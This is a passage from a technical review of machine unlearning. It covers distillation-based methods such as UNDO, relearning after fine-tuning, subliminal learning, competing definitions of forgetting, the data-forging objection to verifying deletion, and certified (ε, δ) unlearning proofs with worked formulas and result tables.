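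The researchers attribute this to too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the number used to pretrain Gemma, whereas at α = 0.6 the language and arithmetic models had needed about 35 and 20 per cent of theirs. A company with its own pretraining data and more computing power might do better, but the experiment does not show this. The experiment also did not include a version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so it shows that UNDO slowed relearning, but not whether the model could still learn the material faster than one that had never learned it.

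### How far unlearning moves the weights

UNDO's results suggest that robust unlearning requires a large change to the weights. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) examined this in image classifiers, where retraining was also feasible. The experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Ordinary airplanes would have been useless for the test, because a model retrained without those pictures still recognizes them. The retrained model recognized slightly fewer than half of the unusual ones.

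Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on these pictures down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100 per cent for some methods, while the retrained model stayed just below 50 per cent. The retrained model had the same fine-tuning, so the extra accuracy must have come from what unlearning had left in the weights.

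A common privacy test failed to detect this. It uses a model's loss on a picture to guess whether the picture was in the training data, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The test was right 52.2 per cent of the time on the retrained model and 51.6 per cent on a model unlearned with SCRUB, which trains a model to disagree with its former outputs on the forget set. But SCRUB was among the methods that fine-tuning reversed most easily. A more elaborate version of the test might have found a difference.

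The distance that unlearning had moved the weights was a better predictor:

distance = square root of the sum of (new weight − old weight)² over all weights

Methods that moved the weights further from the original generally resisted relearning better. A related measure mixes the old and new weights in varying proportions and records the accuracy of each mixture. Accuracy collapsed at intermediate mixtures of the original and retrained models, but not of the original and SCRUB models, which suggests that SCRUB stayed close to the original solution. The distance the weights moved was the more reliable of the two measures.

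Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design new methods. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. The table compares it with continued training on the retain set under weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights. One pass is one run through the training data.

| Method | Forgotten airplanes, after unlearning (%) | Forgotten airplanes, after fine-tuning on retain set (%) | New pictures, after unlearning (%) |
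|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 pass | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Weight decay, 100 passes | 41.8 | 66.1 | 88.2 |
| Weight Distortion, 1 pass | 43.5 | 61.1 | 84.5 |
| Weight Distortion, 100 passes | 45.8 | 58.6 | 86.0 |

One pass of Weight Distortion resisted relearning better than 100 passes with weight decay. But even its best result, 58.6 per cent, was above the retrained model's level, so some trace of the airplanes probably remained. Weight Distortion also made the classifier worse at recognizing new pictures. Another method from the same paper directly maximizes distance from the original weights. It worked well on ResNet-18 but became vulnerable when the same settings were used on a network about twice as large.

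A large distance between a model's new and original weights does not prove erasure. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, can move the weights far without changing the outputs or the course of later fine-tuning. Distance was also a weak predictor in the language models that Chen and colleagues tested. Researchers working on certified unlearning instead try to prove that the new weights are close to those of a retrained model.

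*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) recommends keeping general damage to the model very small. In 50 unlearning runs on language models, it found that forgetting achieved before the retain-set loss had risen by 0.1 per cent survived fine-tuning, while forgetting achieved later was usually reversible. Later training may restore forgotten knowledge as it repairs damage to retained abilities. This could reconcile the finding with UNDO and Weight Distortion, which also cause such damage but repair it themselves before an attacker gets the model.

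### Whether distillation could carry a proof

Distillation into a new network limits how the forget set can reach the final weights. The student starts from random weights, so if the distillation text also leaves out the forget set, the forget set can influence the student only through the teacher's outputs. The student's weights therefore cannot reveal more about the forget set than those outputs do. If the teacher's outputs exactly matched a retrained model's on every passage used, the student would be identical to one distilled from the retrained model. Such a match would prove erasure in the student, though not in the teacher.

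The experiments above do not meet these conditions. The distillation text included Korean, so the student received the forget set as input, although it was trained to match the suppressed model's predictions rather than the actual next tokens. An unlearned teacher also only approximates one retrained without the forget set. A proof would have to bound how much the remaining differences reveal about the forget set and show that training does not amplify them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gives experimental evidence but no such proof.

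Small differences in outputs can carry a lot of information. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teacher models to memorize random labels, which follow no pattern. In their simplest case, the teacher's output was a weighted sum of 1,600 input numbers. Each output gives a student model one equation for the 1,600 unknown weights, so 1,600 independent examples determine them all. When the teacher had memorized about 2,000 examples and the student saw its outputs for four-fifths of them, the student got at least 99 per cent of the remaining labels right. This leak doesn't depend on the student's starting weights, because the equations have only one solution.

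The leak was weaker in GPT-2, an early language model. A teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 80 per cent of the sequences gave the correct label for 65 per cent of the others, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Language models do not always leak this much. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students did not pick up most of the examples that only their teachers had memorized.

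The teachers in these experiments still gave the memorized answers when asked. A student that perfectly copied an unlearned teacher would copy the suppression too. Erasure is harder to prove when a trace of what the teacher learned passes to the student through outputs on unrelated material.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported such traces in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a language model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. Another model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes starts to favour cats too, although the lists never mention them.

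Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated a version of the experiment with handwritten digits. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of noise. The student never trained on a digit or a digit label, yet it recognized 55 per cent of test digits on average, against 10 per cent for guessing.

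According to the theory that Cloud and colleagues proposed, this happens when the student starts sufficiently close to the teacher. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, with δ small. Their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every weight. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and δ is

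δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which is positive whenever Jδ is not zero. The student's first step therefore goes partly towards the teacher's weights, even if the outputs it imitates have nothing to do with the trait.

This applies directly to UNDO. The damaged copy differs from its teacher by

δ = α × (suppressed weights − β × N)

If α is small, imitation begins by pulling the copy back towards the suppressed weights, from which the forgotten knowledge is easy to recover. This fits the finding that small α gave less robustness. The calculation doesn't prove that UNDO fails at large α, because it assumes that δ is small. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points out that the original theorem guarantees only the first step, and later steps may go in other directions.

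In the digit experiment, the pull lasted. Kitkana and Arora found that 78 per cent of the imitation steps also improved digit recognition, although the two directions were almost perpendicular on average. When they removed the small shared part from each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but it still learned to imitate the teacher. This correction requires data that measure the trait. Developers who are unlearning often have such data in the forget set and could try the same correction during distillation, but it would block only the knowledge that those data measure.

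Adding noise does not necessarily stop the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same noise to teacher and student, and animal preferences transferred more strongly than without it, by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. They infer that the traces pass through accidental connections that both models share. UNDO adds noise only to the student, which should disrupt some of these shared connections, but Hadley and Gultepe did not test that case.

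Researchers disagree about whether different starting weights prevent subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it succeeds mainly when teacher and student share starting weights, and only when fine-tuning is restricted to a small set of added weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo found exceptions to both conditions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained students on number lists from teachers that favoured an animal. Among students whose preference for that animal rose above that of every comparison student, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

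UNDO distils from full probabilities rather than sampled text. With full probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that came from the same model as the teacher. Much of the transfer from teacher to student seems fairly direct, because the teacher gave extra probability to animal names even where none appeared in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing the names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, removing the names left almost no transfer in one direction. For unlearning, this suggests checking a teacher's probabilities for forbidden words on harmless text as well as its answers to forbidden questions.

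Tang and colleagues also varied how much pretraining the student had received. Students taken from step 2,000 of 143,000 acquired almost none of the teacher's preference, and students from step 4,000 acquired a measurable amount. A randomly initialized student starts with even less training, but distilling a whole language model continues long enough for the student to become receptive while it is still learning from the teacher.

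## Definitions of forgetting, and which would survive further training

A proof of erasure can show only that a network meets the definition of forgetting it uses. Researchers have used at least six definitions, and some of them don't limit what fine-tuning can bring back. In the comparison below, D is the full training data, F is the forget set, and D∖F is the retain set. A(D) denotes the weights that a training procedure A produces from D, which vary from run to run because training is partly random. The weights after unlearning are u.

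### Definitions based on outputs

The simplest definition asks for low accuracy on the forget set:

accuracy(u, F) ≤ t

where t is a threshold such as the level of guessing. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, included a method that meets this condition trivially. They deleted the part of an image classifier's last layer that produces the score for one class. The error on that class rose to 100 per cent, although every earlier layer stayed as it was. They also tried gradient ascent and training on random labels. When they trained the networks on the forgotten images again, the networks treated with such simple methods quickly returned to perfect performance.

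The condition can also reject a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a classifier without 100 pictures from one class, it misclassified only 19.3 per cent of them. A strict threshold would reject this model but accept the one with the deleted output. Low accuracy at release therefore provides no guarantee about the model after fine-tuning.

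The next definition compares outputs with those of a retrained model. Ren and colleagues write it as

p_u = the p that minimizes distance(p, p\*)

where p\* gives the retrained model's probabilities for every possible answer, and p ranges over the output distributions that the unlearning method can produce. They allow methods that never change the weights, such as adding an instruction x₀ to every prompt x:

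p_u(y | x) = P(y | x, x₀)

If the added text worked perfectly, the model would satisfy the definition with its original weights, and anyone who downloaded them could leave the text out. Even changing the weights so that the outputs match at release does not guarantee that they will still match after fine-tuning. The bilingual model relearned Korean faster than the English-only model it imitated.

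### Weights distributed like a retrained model's

Early work on unlearning concerned simpler systems than deep networks. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015 for systems capable of "forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly" (quoted in Triantafillou et al.). Cao and Yang worked on programs that learn from summary statistics, where deleting an example means correcting some totals. In 2019 Antonio Ginart and colleagues published an efficient deletion method for k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around average points.

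In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues asked for a guarantee that nobody could distinguish a model after data removal from one that had never been trained on that data. They called this a very strong notion of removal and allowed that a weaker one might satisfy the data's owner. They developed a removal method for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of their inputs.

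The usual form of this guarantee is (ε, δ)-unlearning. For every set R of possible weights, it requires

Pr[u ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[u ∈ R] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. The two inequalities keep the distribution of unlearned weights close to that of retrained weights, and smaller ε and δ mean a closer match. With ε = δ = 0 the two distributions are identical. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and retraining from scratch achieves it by construction. The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one record can change the distribution of a computation's results.

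R can be any set of weights, including the set from which a given fine-tuning procedure restores the knowledge within 100 steps. Suppose 1 per cent of retrained models fall in this set. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the first inequality allows at most 1.2 per cent of unlearned models to fall in it. With ε = 5, the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it rules out nothing.

This definition therefore survives fine-tuning when ε and δ are small, but its guarantee is only relative to retrained models. If 99 per cent of retrained models could relearn the knowledge within 100 steps, the second inequality would imply that at least 89 per cent of unlearned models could too.

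Golatkar and colleagues proposed a related definition for deep networks. They apply a scrubbing function S to the trained weights w and require

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D∖F) ) = 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between distributions of weights instead of next-token probabilities. S₀ is a second function, applied to retrained weights, and it must not use the forget set. Without this restriction a developer could leave the original weights alone and let S₀ discard the retrained ones and train a new model on all of D. The divergence would then be zero although nothing had been removed.

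They proved that no computation on the scrubbed weights, including fine-tuning, can reveal more about the forget set, on average, than this divergence. Zero divergence alone does not ensure a useful model, because setting every weight to a constant achieves it. They therefore minimized the sum of the retain-set loss and a multiple of the divergence, and in practice the divergence did not reach zero.

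They could calculate only an upper bound on the information that remained, which ranged from about 3,000 nats for 100 photographs of one celebrity to about 458,000 nats for a whole class of a standard image dataset. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 0.69 nats. Bounds this large cannot rule out the recovery of any particular fact, although the true amounts may be far smaller. Shankar and colleagues found no method, in the families they surveyed, that makes a large language model equivalent to a retrained one.

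### No information in the representations

Another definition looks at the numbers inside the network. Let Z be the representation of a randomly chosen input and Y the label that the model should no longer be able to predict. The condition is

I(Y; Z) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when Z reveals nothing about Y. Rosati and colleagues give an equivalent statement: no decoder, however elaborate, can predict Y from Z better than someone who knows only how common each label is. This is much stronger than the failure of one decoder, since another might succeed.

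Zero mutual information with the target does not guarantee that relearning will be slow. The two-weight network a × b × x has zero mutual information with its target when a = 0 and b = 1, because its output is always 0, yet it learns the target in one step. Fine-tuning depends on how the values a network computes change with its weights, and mutual information describes only the current values.

Researchers also define forgetting using the mutual information between the forget set and the weights, I(F; u). Rosati and colleagues point out that this quantity is defined for a training process in which the data and the resulting weights are random. A single fixed set of weights has no I(F; u) of its own. A certificate based on it must therefore specify whether it covers every released model, the average model, or a stated share of models.

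### Poor performance at nearby weights

Fine-tuning moves the weights, so a definition might require the model to perform poorly on what it forgot across a whole region of weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, tested this with a recovery attack that trains a model on the forgotten class but keeps the weights within a distance η of where they started. They used image classifiers trained partly on pictures altered to hinder learning, and then removed one class from them.

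The attack restored the class almost fully after gradient ascent and after an influence-function update, which estimates how the weights would differ without the removed data and applies that change. Classifiers that unlearned by fine-tuning on the retain set stayed close to the retrained model at η = 0.4 and recovered less than it did at η = 0.8. Removing an unaltered class gave similar results.

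In its plainest form, the definition is

accuracy(u + v, F) ≤ t for every change v with ‖v‖ ≤ η

where ‖v‖ is the length of the change, measured as the distance between the old and new weights. Zhang and colleagues prove a probabilistic version. They add random noise to the weights u + v and bound the accuracy of the resulting model with a stated probability. Their bound covers a typical noisy model near u, and it can miss rare points where the accuracy is high.

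If the network performs poorly everywhere in the region, the guarantee is absolute until fine-tuning moves the weights outside it. If the gradient is never longer than 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step moves the weights by at most 0.02, so leaving a region of radius 0.4 takes at least 20 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, it could take two. An attacker could also move the weights out of the region without any training, by reparameterizing the network in a way that preserves every output.

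### Recovery time

Rosati and colleagues define resistance directly in terms of fine-tuning. For a fine-tuning procedure P, the recovery time is

τ(u; P) = the smallest number of steps after which the expected loss on the attack data is at most a chosen threshold

The expectation is an average over any randomness in P. A model satisfies the definition if

τ(u; P) ≥ B for every procedure P in a stated family

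where B is the guaranteed minimum number of steps. Each P specifies which weights to train, the rule for updating them, the step sizes, and how to sample the data. The family can include preparation before training, such as a reparameterization. B does not count this preparation, so a guarantee about an attacker's total cost needs a separate estimate of it.

This guarantee is absolute and survives fine-tuning by definition, but only for procedures in the family. If the family is too narrow, the guarantee can be correct but almost worthless. For example, when both weights of the two-weight network are 0, its recovery time under ordinary gradient descent is infinite, so a certificate covering only gradient descent from the released weights would be correct. But an attacker who first changes both weights to 0.1 can bring the output to 0.997x in eight gradient descent steps with learning rate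 0.5.

Slow recovery does not imply erasure either, because a model might retain traces of the forget set but be difficult to fine-tune on anything.

| Definition | Condition at release | What follows after fine-tuning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | accuracy(u, F) ≤ t | Nothing | The network can hide an answer and keep what produced it |
| Matching outputs | p_u close to p\* | Nothing | Equal outputs do not imply equal gradients |
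| Matching distribution of weights | (ε, δ)-unlearning; exact if both are 0 | A relative guarantee | Fine-tuning cannot separate the two distributions further |
| No information in representations | I(Y; Z) = 0 | Nothing | Present representations do not determine how they change |
| Poor performance nearby | accuracy(u + v, F) ≤ t for all ‖v‖ ≤ η | An absolute guarantee within distance η | Training can leave the region |
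| Long recovery time | τ(u; P) ≥ B for every P in the family | An absolute guarantee for that family | The condition itself limits fine-tuning |

### Removing examples or removing a concept

The guarantee in the third row depends on which data is left out of the retrained model's training set. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. In their terms, (ε, δ)-unlearning is a definition of untraining.

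In their example, the forget set holds two circles and a star. Perfect untraining makes the model fail only on the star, while perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star" makes it fail on every circle and star, including those outside the forget set.

A measure of memorization helps to explain the difference:

memorization of x = Pr[a model trained on D is right about x] − Pr[a model trained on D without x is right about x]

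Here "right" means giving the label in the dataset. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a chair, almost no model will answer "chair" unless it trained on that picture, so the score is high. An ordinary picture of a cat has a low score, because a model can learn to label it correctly from other pictures of cats. If a forget set contains only low-scoring pictures, untraining may require no change to the model.

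A model trained with differential privacy depends so little on any one record that it already meets the requirement for untraining a single record. A company could truthfully certify that it had untrained one document about a virus while the model retained all of the document's information from other sources. The guarantee weakens for larger forget sets. In the simplest form of differential privacy, ε for one record becomes kε for k records.

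For unlearning in their stricter sense, Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a different definition. Let F_full contain every example in the training data that shows the unwanted behaviour, and let F be the part of it that the developer has found. The unlearned model should then be indistinguishable from

A(D∖F_full)

although the unlearning method receives only F. They deliberately leave open how to measure "indistinguishable", and (ε, δ) inequalities are one option.

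F_full is hard to identify because a few examples do not determine which behaviour they represent. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues on removing corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only some of the corrupted examples.

Someone applying unlearning to another company's language model may not know whether the forget set was in its training data. If it was not, D∖F is the same as D, so the original model counts as a retrained model and doing nothing would satisfy the definition of exact unlearning.

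Even removing a complete F_full may leave a capability in place. If a developer removes every page stating that 17 × 23 = 391, a model trained on the remaining pages can still learn to multiply and work out the answer. A proof that the unlearned model matches this retrained model would be valid, but it would not show that the unlearned model cannot produce 391.

The same can happen with hazardous knowledge if a model can work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry or biology. Rosati and colleagues point out that if a developer excludes a randomly drawn harmful dataset from training, the weights contain no information about that particular draw, but the safe data may still support the harmful task.

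### The objection that weights cannot prove forgetting

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can show from a model's weights that it has forgotten something, because the same weights could have come from different data. They compare training to building a Lego castle with borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder can return the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle unchanged. A dishonest builder could also paint different bricks to look identical.

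Different training examples can produce the same model because each training step usually averages the gradients of a small batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and two examples with gradients 2 and 4 give an average of 3. Two other examples with gradients 1 and 5 give the same average, and so the same new weight. A company asked to remove the first example could put the second pair in its training log and claim that the model had never trained on the first one.

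Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a real network, the gradients have to match for every weight, so the forger looks for a close match rather than an exact one. A verifier who recomputes the logged steps has to tolerate small errors, because computers can round the same calculation differently. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for two datasets drawn from the same source, the probability that a batch can be forged to within any chosen error approaches 1 as the batches grow.

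"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure used, and that a company has to let outsiders check which procedure it ran. Certified methods need this check too, because a theorem about an algorithm doesn't apply if the company ran a different one.

The objection defeats any claim of forgetting that rests on one model's weights being close to those of one retrained model. It is weaker against (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares procedures rather than single models. Weights that some dataset without F could have produced may still be an unlikely result of retraining. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could match the whole distribution by choosing which examples to sample, but this would change the training procedure A, which the definition holds fixed.

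How the weights were produced matters less for relearning than for deletion. Two identical sets of weights respond identically to the same fine-tuning, whatever data produced them, so an absolute guarantee about recovery time can depend on the released weights alone. A company that promises to delete a record, however, has to show what it did.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues later disputed how easily anyone can forge a log in practice, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They measured the rounding differences between repeated runs of the same training steps. Existing forging methods left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier could detect them easily. They also report that Baluta and colleagues take a stricter position, arguing that a verifier should accept no error. This is feasible only with the original hardware and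 software.

For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues turned the search for a perfect forgery into a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but a usable one must be valid data, such as pictures with pixel values between 0 and 255. They conjecture that finding a usable solution may be computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forging examples are. Under certain regularity conditions, the volume of examples whose gradient comes within ε of the target (here ε is an error in the gradient) is at most proportional to

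ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in an example and r counts the directions in which changing the example barely changes its gradient. If d − r = 20, reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 shrinks this bound by a factor of 10²⁰. A randomly drawn example will almost never work, so Dixit and colleagues expect forgers to need unusual data that statistical tests could detect.

These results suggest that known forgeries can be detected, but an audit is still needed. Detection requires access to the training log, and a forger can search for suitable examples instead of drawing them at random. An exact duplicate of the deleted example would also pass every test, since it gives the same gradient and looks like ordinary data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore combines defences against two published forging methods with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a computation correctly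 without revealing the data.

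## Proofs that an unlearned model is close to a retrained one

Certified unlearning gives a guarantee relative to a retrained model because fine-tuning cannot move two close distributions of weights further apart. The proof takes a few lines and covers every fine-tuning procedure. Producing weights that are close enough is much harder. For neural networks, researchers have proved closeness only on a small scale or with an ε too large to limit relearning.

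### Why closeness survives fine-tuning

Take a fixed fine-tuning procedure, such as 100 steps on the forget set at a stated learning rate, and a fixed test of whether the knowledge has come back. Suppose first that the procedure involves no randomness, so that each set of starting weights leads either to recovery or to failure. Let R contain all the starting weights that lead to recovery. A model recovers exactly when its weights are in R, so the first inequality in the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning becomes

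P(recovery, unlearned) ≤ e^ε × P(recovery, retrained) + δ

Real fine-tuning shuffles its data at random. Each possible shuffle has its own set R, and the inequality holds for every shuffle, so it also holds after averaging over them, with the same ε and δ.

The argument does not depend on any property of neural networks or gradients, so it holds for any number of training steps, any learning rate and any reparameterization before training. It also holds if an attacker inspects the weights before choosing how to train, as long as the rule for choosing counts as part of the procedure and is also applied to the retrained model.

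Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If an attack succeeds against 2 per cent of retrained models, its chance of success against the unlearned model is at most 2.718 × 0.02 + 0.00001, or about 5.4 per cent. If it succeeds against 90 per cent of retrained models, the same formula gives 245 per cent, which sets no limit. The definition's other inequality, applied to the attack's failures, gives a slightly better bound. The attack fails against 10 per cent of retrained models, so it must fail against the unlearned model at least 3.7 per cent of the time. Its chance of success is therefore at most 96.3 per cent, a limit still too high to be useful as protection.

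The certificate supplies only the factor e^ε and the term δ. Measuring the 2 per cent still requires training several models without the forget set and attacking them.

### What the attacker may know

The attacker may have the forget set, the retain set and the code of the unlearning method. The inequality holds for each forget set separately, so an attack can use that set freely. The inequality does not cover an attacker who also has the original weights, or anything computed from them other than the unlearned model.

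If a company has already published the original model, anyone who kept a copy still has everything it learned. Many certified methods add random noise to hide the remaining difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. If a company released 100 unlearned versions of one model, each with fresh noise, averaging them would cut the noise to a tenth and could expose that difference.

In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) show how much the original model can reveal about removed data. They trained a network to classify celebrity photographs by gender, then retrained it without some of the celebrities. They tried to identify the removed celebrities with attacks scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attack that used only the retrained network's outputs scored 0.50, while one that compared them with the original network's outputs scored 0.81, even though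 retraining is exact unlearning. Mu and Klabjan caution that such attacks are also affected by differences between the groups of people photographed.

### The objection from altered pictures

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, argue that certified closeness leaves a gap. They take a forgotten picture and change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The unlearned model may still classify the altered picture correctly when the retrained model does not, which they call residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, more than 7 per cent of the forgotten pictures showed it. They measure it with the ratio

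(share of altered versions that the unlearned model gets right) / (share that the retrained model gets right)

and treat values above 1 as a privacy risk.

They also prove that, under assumptions about the shape of the data, some disagreement on or near a picture is inevitable. For pictures with many pixels, the probability of this disagreement is at least about 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is about 0.003 per cent when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

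Altering a picture and checking the model's answer is a procedure applied to the weights, just as fine-tuning is, so the definition of closeness covers it. The chance that it succeeds against the unlearned model is at most e^ε times its chance against a retrained model, plus δ. Hsu and colleagues themselves note that closeness still holds after any such processing. The certificate cannot rule out a disagreement between one particular unlearned model and one particular retrained model, but two retrained models with different random starting weights would also disagree on some pictures, although neither has seen the forget set.

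For the same reason, the average ratio can be slightly above 1 without any leak. Suppose that, depending on its starting weights, a retrained model recognizes either half or all of the altered versions of a picture, with equal probability. Comparing two such models gives ratios of 1, 1, 2 and ½ equally often, and these average 1.125. The test is still useful if the experimenter compares the unlearned model with many retrained ones, because a large and consistent excess over 1 would show that the unlearning method does not achieve a small ε.

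### Getting close, then adding noise

Most certificates come from two steps. The developer first computes weights that provably lie within some distance Δ of the retrained weights, and then adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every weight. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, use the standard formula for the noise's standard deviation:

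σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ, the distance the noise has to hide. Each weight gets its own noise of this size, so the total length of the noise is about σ times the square root of the number of weights. That is about 16,000 times Δ in a network with 11 million weights, and it would be about 430,000 times Δ in a language model with 8 billion. The first step therefore has to produce weights extremely close to the retrained ones, or the noise will wreck the model.

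For simple models this is possible. Guo and colleagues worked with linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Retraining would lead to the bottom of the retain set's bowl, and a Newton step jumps almost straight there:

new weights = old weights − H⁻¹ × gradient of the retain-set loss

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss on each number x is ½(w − x)². Training on 2, 4 and 9 gives their average, w = 5. To remove the 9, the developer computes the average slope on the other two numbers, which is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The curvature is 1, so the new weight is 5 − 2 = 3, exactly the average of 2 and 4. If the loss is not a perfect parabola, a small error remains, which the noise is meant to mask. According to Mu and Klabjan's comparison of methods, the noise required by Guo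 and colleagues' method is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training set.

A deep network's loss has many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one. The loss can also be nearly flat in some directions, which makes H⁻¹ enormous. Zhang and colleagues handle both problems. They add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, and they keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C during training. They then prove that

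Δ ≤ 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

where M measures how quickly the curvature changes and λ_min is the smallest curvature at the original weights, which is usually zero or negative in a deep network.

If λ_min is zero or negative, this bound is never less than 2C, but any two weight vectors shorter than C are already at most 2C apart, however they were trained. The developer could therefore skip the Newton step, add noise to the original weights, and obtain a certificate at least as good. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, C was 20, so the trivial bound was 40. The calculated bound fell from about 35,000 to 43.8 as λ increased, while the measured distance to the retrained weights stayed near 26. Mu and Klabjan similarly object that choosing at random among the permitted weights would require noise on a comparable scale.

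Zhang and colleagues chose a noise level that preserved accuracy and then calculated the ε and δ they could certify at that level. The values of ε ranged from 100 to 5,000, and those of δ from 0.1 to 1. Even at ε = 100, the factor e^ε has 44 digits, and when δ is 1, any two models satisfy the definition. The researchers also assumed values for constants such as M because they could not compute them for a real network.

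### Noisy fine-tuning on the retain set

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid these constants. Their proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss or about how the original model was trained. The main version of the method works as follows:

1. Shrink the original weight vector, if necessary, so that its length is at most C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on a random batch of retained data, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
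3. Update the weights with the formula below, and repeat from the second step until there have been T updates.
4. Train normally on the retain set, without shrinking or noise, until accuracy recovers.

new weights = old weights − γ × (shrunken gradient + λ × old weights) + noise

Here γ is the learning rate and λ sets how strongly each step pulls the weights towards zero.

For the proof, imagine applying the same updates to a model retrained without the forget set. After the first step the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. The shrunken gradients can push them apart by at most 2γC₁ per update, however irregular the loss is. Each round of noise hides part of the gap. With λ = 0, the method is (ε, δ)-certified if the noise variance in each update is

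σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T)

Step 4 needs no noise because it uses only retained data and so cannot weaken the certificate, for the same reason that an attacker's fine-tuning cannot.

The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy updates. "Retrained" in the bound on relearning must therefore also mean this noisy model, which may relearn at a different speed from one retrained without the noise.

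A second version shrinks the weights at every update and then adds noise. Each update multiplies δ by a factor below 1, so the number of updates needed to reach a given δ grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on a network with about 4,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and on one with about 20,000 weights for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random tenth of the data, and the target was ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed on CIFAR-10. The baseline in the third column adds all its noise at once and then trains normally.

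| Accuracy reached (%) | Retraining | Noise added once | Shrinking gradients | Shrinking weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings over retraining were as much as half at low accuracy and about a fifth at 50 per cent accuracy. Even 50 per cent is far below the 93 per cent that Hsu and colleagues' larger retrained network achieved on CIFAR-10.

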